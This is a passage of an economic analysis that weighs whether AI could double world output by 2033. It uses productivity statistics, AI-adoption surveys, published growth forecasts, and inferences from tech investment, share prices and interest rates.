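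Ordinary growth of 3.1% a year would double world output by about 2049, so none of these objections could prevent a doubling forever. For each objection, the table lists the conditions under which it would delay an AI-driven doubling and those under which AI would never cause one.

| Objection | Delays the doubling if | Rules it out if |
|---|---|---|
| Weak links (elasticity of 0.3) | AI takes over the remaining tasks slowly | People always have to do over 60% of tasks, or over 20% if workers can't change jobs |
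| Small savings | AI models need more years to improve | AI never saves much more than the tools of 2023 |
| Slow adoption | Firms take a decade or more to reorganise | Most firms never reorganise |
| Physical work | Capable robots arrive in the 2030s | Robots remain too expensive or clumsy for most manual jobs, and people can't make up for it |
| Laws and pauses | Restrictions last several years | Governments keep strict limits in force worldwide |
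| Uncounted benefits | Free services displace paid ones for a time | Most gains are free or cancel out between rivals |

The conditions in the right-hand column are hard to meet, and several would have to last for decades. Those in the middle column are much easier to meet, and one of them may be enough to make the 2033 forecast wrong, because every slow year raises the growth rate needed in the remaining years.

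## What do economic data, forecasters and markets say so far?

Faster growth from AI should appear early in labour productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour of work. American productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% within that quarter, because output grew by 3.7% while hours worked barely changed. Single quarters are a poor guide because the quarterly rate varies widely, and it was 5.2% a year earlier.

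Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Even if AI explained the whole increase of 0.7 percentage points, that would be less than a tenth of the acceleration needed for world GDP to double by 2033. AI can't explain all of it, because the period includes three years before the release of ChatGPT. Productivity growth has also slowed as AI use has spread, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

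These figures are too imprecise to reveal a small effect, though they would clearly show growth of 10% a year. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for six quarters in 2024 and 2025, which raised measured growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That increase is larger than the entire effect Acemoglu expects from AI.

Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect the share to fall if machines were taking over people's work, but it was already falling long before generative AI.

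### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends about 200,000 firms a survey that asks whether they have used AI, and it returns to the same firm every twelve weeks (Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms that had used AI in any part of the business rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, half of American firms will use AI by late 2029.

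Longer comparisons are unreliable because the bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and then it broadened the wording. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share saying yes jumped from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, and much of that jump must come from the broader wording. In October 2026, an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the next results. The share saying yes dipped slightly in those results and was 25.0% in the following survey.

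Only about 10% of firms responded to a special set of questions on AI, according to the National Academies. That still produced about 117,000 responses, but the results could be misleading if firms interested in AI were more likely to answer.

The headline share also gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses those special questions, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firms expected the unweighted share to reach 22% within six months, and it very nearly did. Most firms that used AI used it in three or fewer areas of the business, such as sales.

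Other surveys find similar levels of use. The share of American workers who use generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, as did 52% of firms with at least 250, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

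Adoption surveys measure how widely AI is used, which limits how large its economic effect can be so far, but they don't measure how much it has raised anyone's output. A firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts.

### What executives have noticed

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had changed neither productivity nor employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

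They expected more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. The extra output comes to less than 0.3% a year. Doubling world GDP by 2033 would take more than 25 times as much extra growth.

Executives' impressions are a rough measure, because a productivity gain of 1% is easy to overlook when prices, staff and customers are all changing. A survey of existing firms also leaves out companies that have not been founded yet. Most executives have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2029, but they decide how quickly their firms reorganise around it, so their modest plans are evidence that adoption will take time.

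### Forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025. Ten of them put the increase at between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points. Two put it at 2.5 to 2.8 points, and the remaining two at 18 and 30.

The table combines most of his list with forecasts from people in or close to the AI industry. One is from Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, who discussed the next 15 years on a podcast by Epoch AI, where both work. Another is from Musk, who predicted in May 2026 that the economy would be "probably twice its current size in 5, maybe 6 years", according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). That would put the doubling around 2031 or 2032, though it is unclear from the quote whether he meant the American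 economy or the world's. The forecast is more modest than his claim in December 2025 that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years.

| Forecast | Date | Region | Period | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | United States | Ten years | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | United States | To 2035 | +0.15 points |
| IMF economists | April 2025 | Europe | Five years | +0.2 points |
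| European Central Bank | March 2025 | Euro area | Ten years | +0.3 points |
| OECD economists | December 2024 | United States | Ten years | +0.25–0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Not specified | Ten years | +0.7–1.3 points |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | United States | Ten years after wide adoption | +1.5 points |
| Bank for International Settlements | May 2024 | Not specified | Ten years | +2.5 points |
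| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | United States | Ten years, then 1 point | +2.8 points |
| Sevilla and Edelman | 2025 | Rich economies | By 2035 | 10% in total |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | Not specified | No date | 10–20% in total |
| Musk | May 2026 | Not specified | Five to six years | 12–15% in total |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Not specified | Full automation in 20 years | 18% in total |
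| GATE, default settings | March 2025 | World | By 2035 | 30% in total |

Some rows show forecasts of GDP and others of labour productivity, while those for Acemoglu, the European Central Bank and the OECD show total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. These differences matter for the lowest forecasts. For example, the OECD's 0.25–0.6 points of total factor productivity correspond to 0.4–0.9 points of labour productivity, because firms invest more when their equipment becomes more useful.

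The low forecasts also agree partly because they share methods and numbers. The IMF economists reused Acemoglu's method and his main numbers, including the 23% of exposed tasks he expects firms to automate profitably. The European Central Bank used the same method, the Penn Wharton Budget Model used the same 23%, and Aghion and Bunel based one of their two estimates on revised versions of his numbers. If 23% is too low, several of these forecasts are too low. The Bank for International Settlements took its figure for AI's effect on productivity, 1.5 points, from earlier work, including Goldman Sachs's, and calculated the resulting effect on GDP.

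### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gap between the two camps mainly to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence. If they are right, economists who assume very capable AI should also forecast very fast growth, and some do. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that machines can do all work within 20 years, and growth in their model rises to about 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, output doubles every four years.

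The GATE model, which produced the highest forecast in the table, gives a result typical of economists' forecasts when it uses Acemoglu's assumption about how much work AI will automate. Acemoglu assumed that firms would profitably automate 4.6% of all tasks within ten years. In the GATE formula used earlier, unlimited AI labour in 4.6% of tasks raises output by at most 7%, or 13% if the rest of the capital stock grows along with output. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.7–1.2 percentage points to annual growth.

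The agreement disappears when AI can do more. With 40% of tasks automated, Acemoglu's formula gives a total gain of 15% under the generous assumptions tried earlier, while GATE's gives at least 118%. His formula includes only the cost saved on existing work. GATE's also includes the gains from displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks and from AI doing far more of the automated work than people ever did. In their debate, Besiroglu and Clancy also disagreed widely about growth, even after assuming that AI could do nearly everything.

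So different expectations about AI explain most of the gap between 0.07 and 30 points, but even if we knew what AI will be able to do, we would not know how fast the economy would grow. Disagreement about AI's economic effects matters a great deal for a doubling by 2033, which requires very capable AI.

### Ten percent by 2035

Sevilla and Edelman project growth of 10% a year by 2035, a forecast they expect economists to consider far too high and AI people to consider far too low.

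Their forecast has two stages. In the first, which lasts until about 2030, companies keep building larger data centres and AI revenue reaches several hundred billion dollars a year. They thought this might raise growth in rich economies from about 2% a year to 4%. The revenue alone would not raise growth that much. An increase of $300 billion in one year, even if it were all new output, would add about 0.9% to American GDP and 0.2% to the world's. The forecast therefore also depends on a large contribution from construction, or on benefits to customers well above what they pay.

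In the second stage, AI learns to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, which they expected around 2034 or 2035. One of them gave a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They estimated that 30% of American working time goes on tasks that need no physical presence, and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that automating 1% of all tasks in a year adds one percentage point to that year's growth. By this rule, raising growth from 2% to 10% means automating 8% of tasks a year, which would use up the 30% in less than four years. So they expected 10% growth to last only "a few years" without robots.

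Edelman mainly objects that GATE, her own organisation's model, lets investors bet everything on a forecast. She thinks investors instead spend some multiple of what AI already earns, perhaps ten times, and that each further tenfold expansion takes a year longer than the one before. This is one reason the pair's forecast is so much lower than GATE's.

Their forecast is still too slow for a doubling by the early 2030s. If the whole world followed it, growth would be 3% until 2029 and 4% in 2030, then rise steadily to 10% in 2035. World output would be about 37% above its 2026 level in 2033 and would reach double that level around the end of 2037.

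### What tech companies' spending implies

Finance professor Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, infer a forecast from the five hyperscalers' spending on data centres. They assume that the companies expect at least to break even on this spending, and calculate how productive AI would have to become for them to do so.

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. The Wachters assume that this only replaced equipment as it wore out. If a quarter of it wears out each year, the companies owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027, they will have spent about $2,452 billion, including the Wachters' own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. Some of that replaces old equipment and the rest adds to the stock. If *m* is the size of the new stock relative to the old one, then

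*m* = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

In their model, a company wants 2.7 times as much capital only if the AI business has become 2.7 times as productive. They call such a jump a boom. The AI sector produced about 3% of American output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 raises GDP by about 5%.

The Wachters then allow for further breakthroughs, assuming a 50% chance of another equally large boom in 2029 and the same chance again in 2030. This gives three outcomes.

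| Further booms | Assumed probability | Extra American GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $0.4 trillion a year |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1.2 trillion a year |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3.2 trillion a year |

The highest outcome, 58%, equals 6.8% a year over the seven years from 2024 to 2030, on top of ordinary growth. If the whole 58% came after 2026 and the economy also grew by its usual 3% a year, output in 2033 would be at most 95% above its 2026 level, just short of double.

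But these percentages are for the United States. The hyperscalers build and sell worldwide, and the world economy is about four times the size of the US economy, so the same extra output would raise world GDP by only about 15%. Even the singularity outcome doesn't support the spending trend, which reaches $6.7 trillion in 2030, more than twice the yearly investment in the table's last row.

The size of the gains depends on how much output each dollar of equipment supports. The Wachters assume that AI capital must earn 40 cents a year per dollar: 15 for investors and 25 to cover wear. They also assume that capital receives a third of the sector's income, so each dollar of equipment must support $1.20 of output. If computing power received two-thirds of the sector's income, as in the earlier calculation of what a lab has to charge, each dollar would support 60 cents of output, and the gains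 in the table would shrink by about half.

The Wachters also chose the 50% probabilities, because an even chance expresses the greatest uncertainty. The spending data therefore support only the first boom.

Companies may be wrong to expect even that boom. The same method applied to Britain in 1847 would have implied that railways were about to become far more profitable, but three years later their ordinary shares paid 1.83%. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could reflect a bubble. Companies could also overbuild because each expects to win a market that only one can win. When the Wachters repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the sole survivor, the required productivity gain was still twofold for Amazon and sixfold for Oracle. On the other hand, spending may understate what managers expect from AI if cautious managers invest less than their expectations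 justify, as Amodei did when he ordered computing power for Anthropic.

The Wachters interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. Reaching that level would take one more boom than their singularity outcome allows, and $52 trillion is only about two-fifths of the extra output needed to double world GDP.

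### What share prices imply

Share prices also indicate how much growth investors expect, because they depend on expected dividends. In May 2026, the dividends of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were worth 1.06% of its price. The Wachters assume that shareholders want a return of about 8% a year after inflation. With dividends at about 1% of the price, shareholders would get that return only if dividends grew by about 7% a year indefinitely. From this, they derive a 4% chance of a new AI boom in each year after 2030.

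That reading is probably too optimistic. American companies also return cash by buying back shares, and each percentage point of buybacks would lower the growth that shareholders need by one point. If shareholders accepted a 6% return, the required growth would fall by another two points. Dividends also can't grow by 7% a year forever in an economy that grows by 3%, for the same reason that AI spending can't.

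### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Companies that expect a boom also want to borrow to invest in it. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates have to rise. A standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *ψ*

Here *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, and *ψ* measures how willing they are to shift consumption between years. The Wachters use 2% for *ρ* and 1 for *ψ*. With these values, if everyone were certain that consumption would grow by 10% a year, the real interest rate would be about 12%.

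The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates. In their calculations for May 2026, the Wachters use a yield of 2.7% on the 30-year bonds. If investors had been sure that world GDP would double by 2033, with growth of 10.4% a year for seven years and 3% a year afterwards, average growth over the 30 years would be 1.7 percentage points higher than without the doubling. The yield should be higher by about the same amount. Under the formula, it would be nearly 7%.

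A yield of 2.7% therefore suggests that investors don't confidently expect a doubling, though they may see a small chance of one. If they put the chance at 10%, the yield would rise by only about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves bond prices. The formula also predicts the level of interest rates badly. Even without AI, the Wachters' fuller version, which allows for risk, gives a safe rate of 3.6%, almost a point above the actual yield.

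Uncertainty about AI weakens the signal further. In the Wachters' calculations, an economy that consisted entirely of the AI sector would on average grow 3.7 percentage points faster, but the safe interest rate would rise by only about half a point if people were moderately averse to risk. The growth would come in rare jumps, and investors would still want safe bonds for the years between them, which would keep bond yields down. The extra return they want from shares over safe bonds would rise from about 0.4 to 3.5 points. If people cared less about risk, the safe rate would rise by two points.

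Interest rates could also stay low if most people expected the gains from AI to go to others. A worker who fears losing her job to AI has reason to save more, even if she expects the economy to grow quickly.

Government debt makes the yields even harder to interpret. American public debt is about 120% of GDP, and lenders want some compensation for the risk that the government won't repay in full. If AI raised growth by two percentage points a year for 30 years, and the government otherwise borrowed as planned, debt would fall to about 65% of GDP. The Wachters estimate that the lower risk could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in interest rates, so better growth prospects might barely show in bond yields. Larger budget deficits and borrowing for data centres, by contrast, can push yields up even when nobody expects faster growth.
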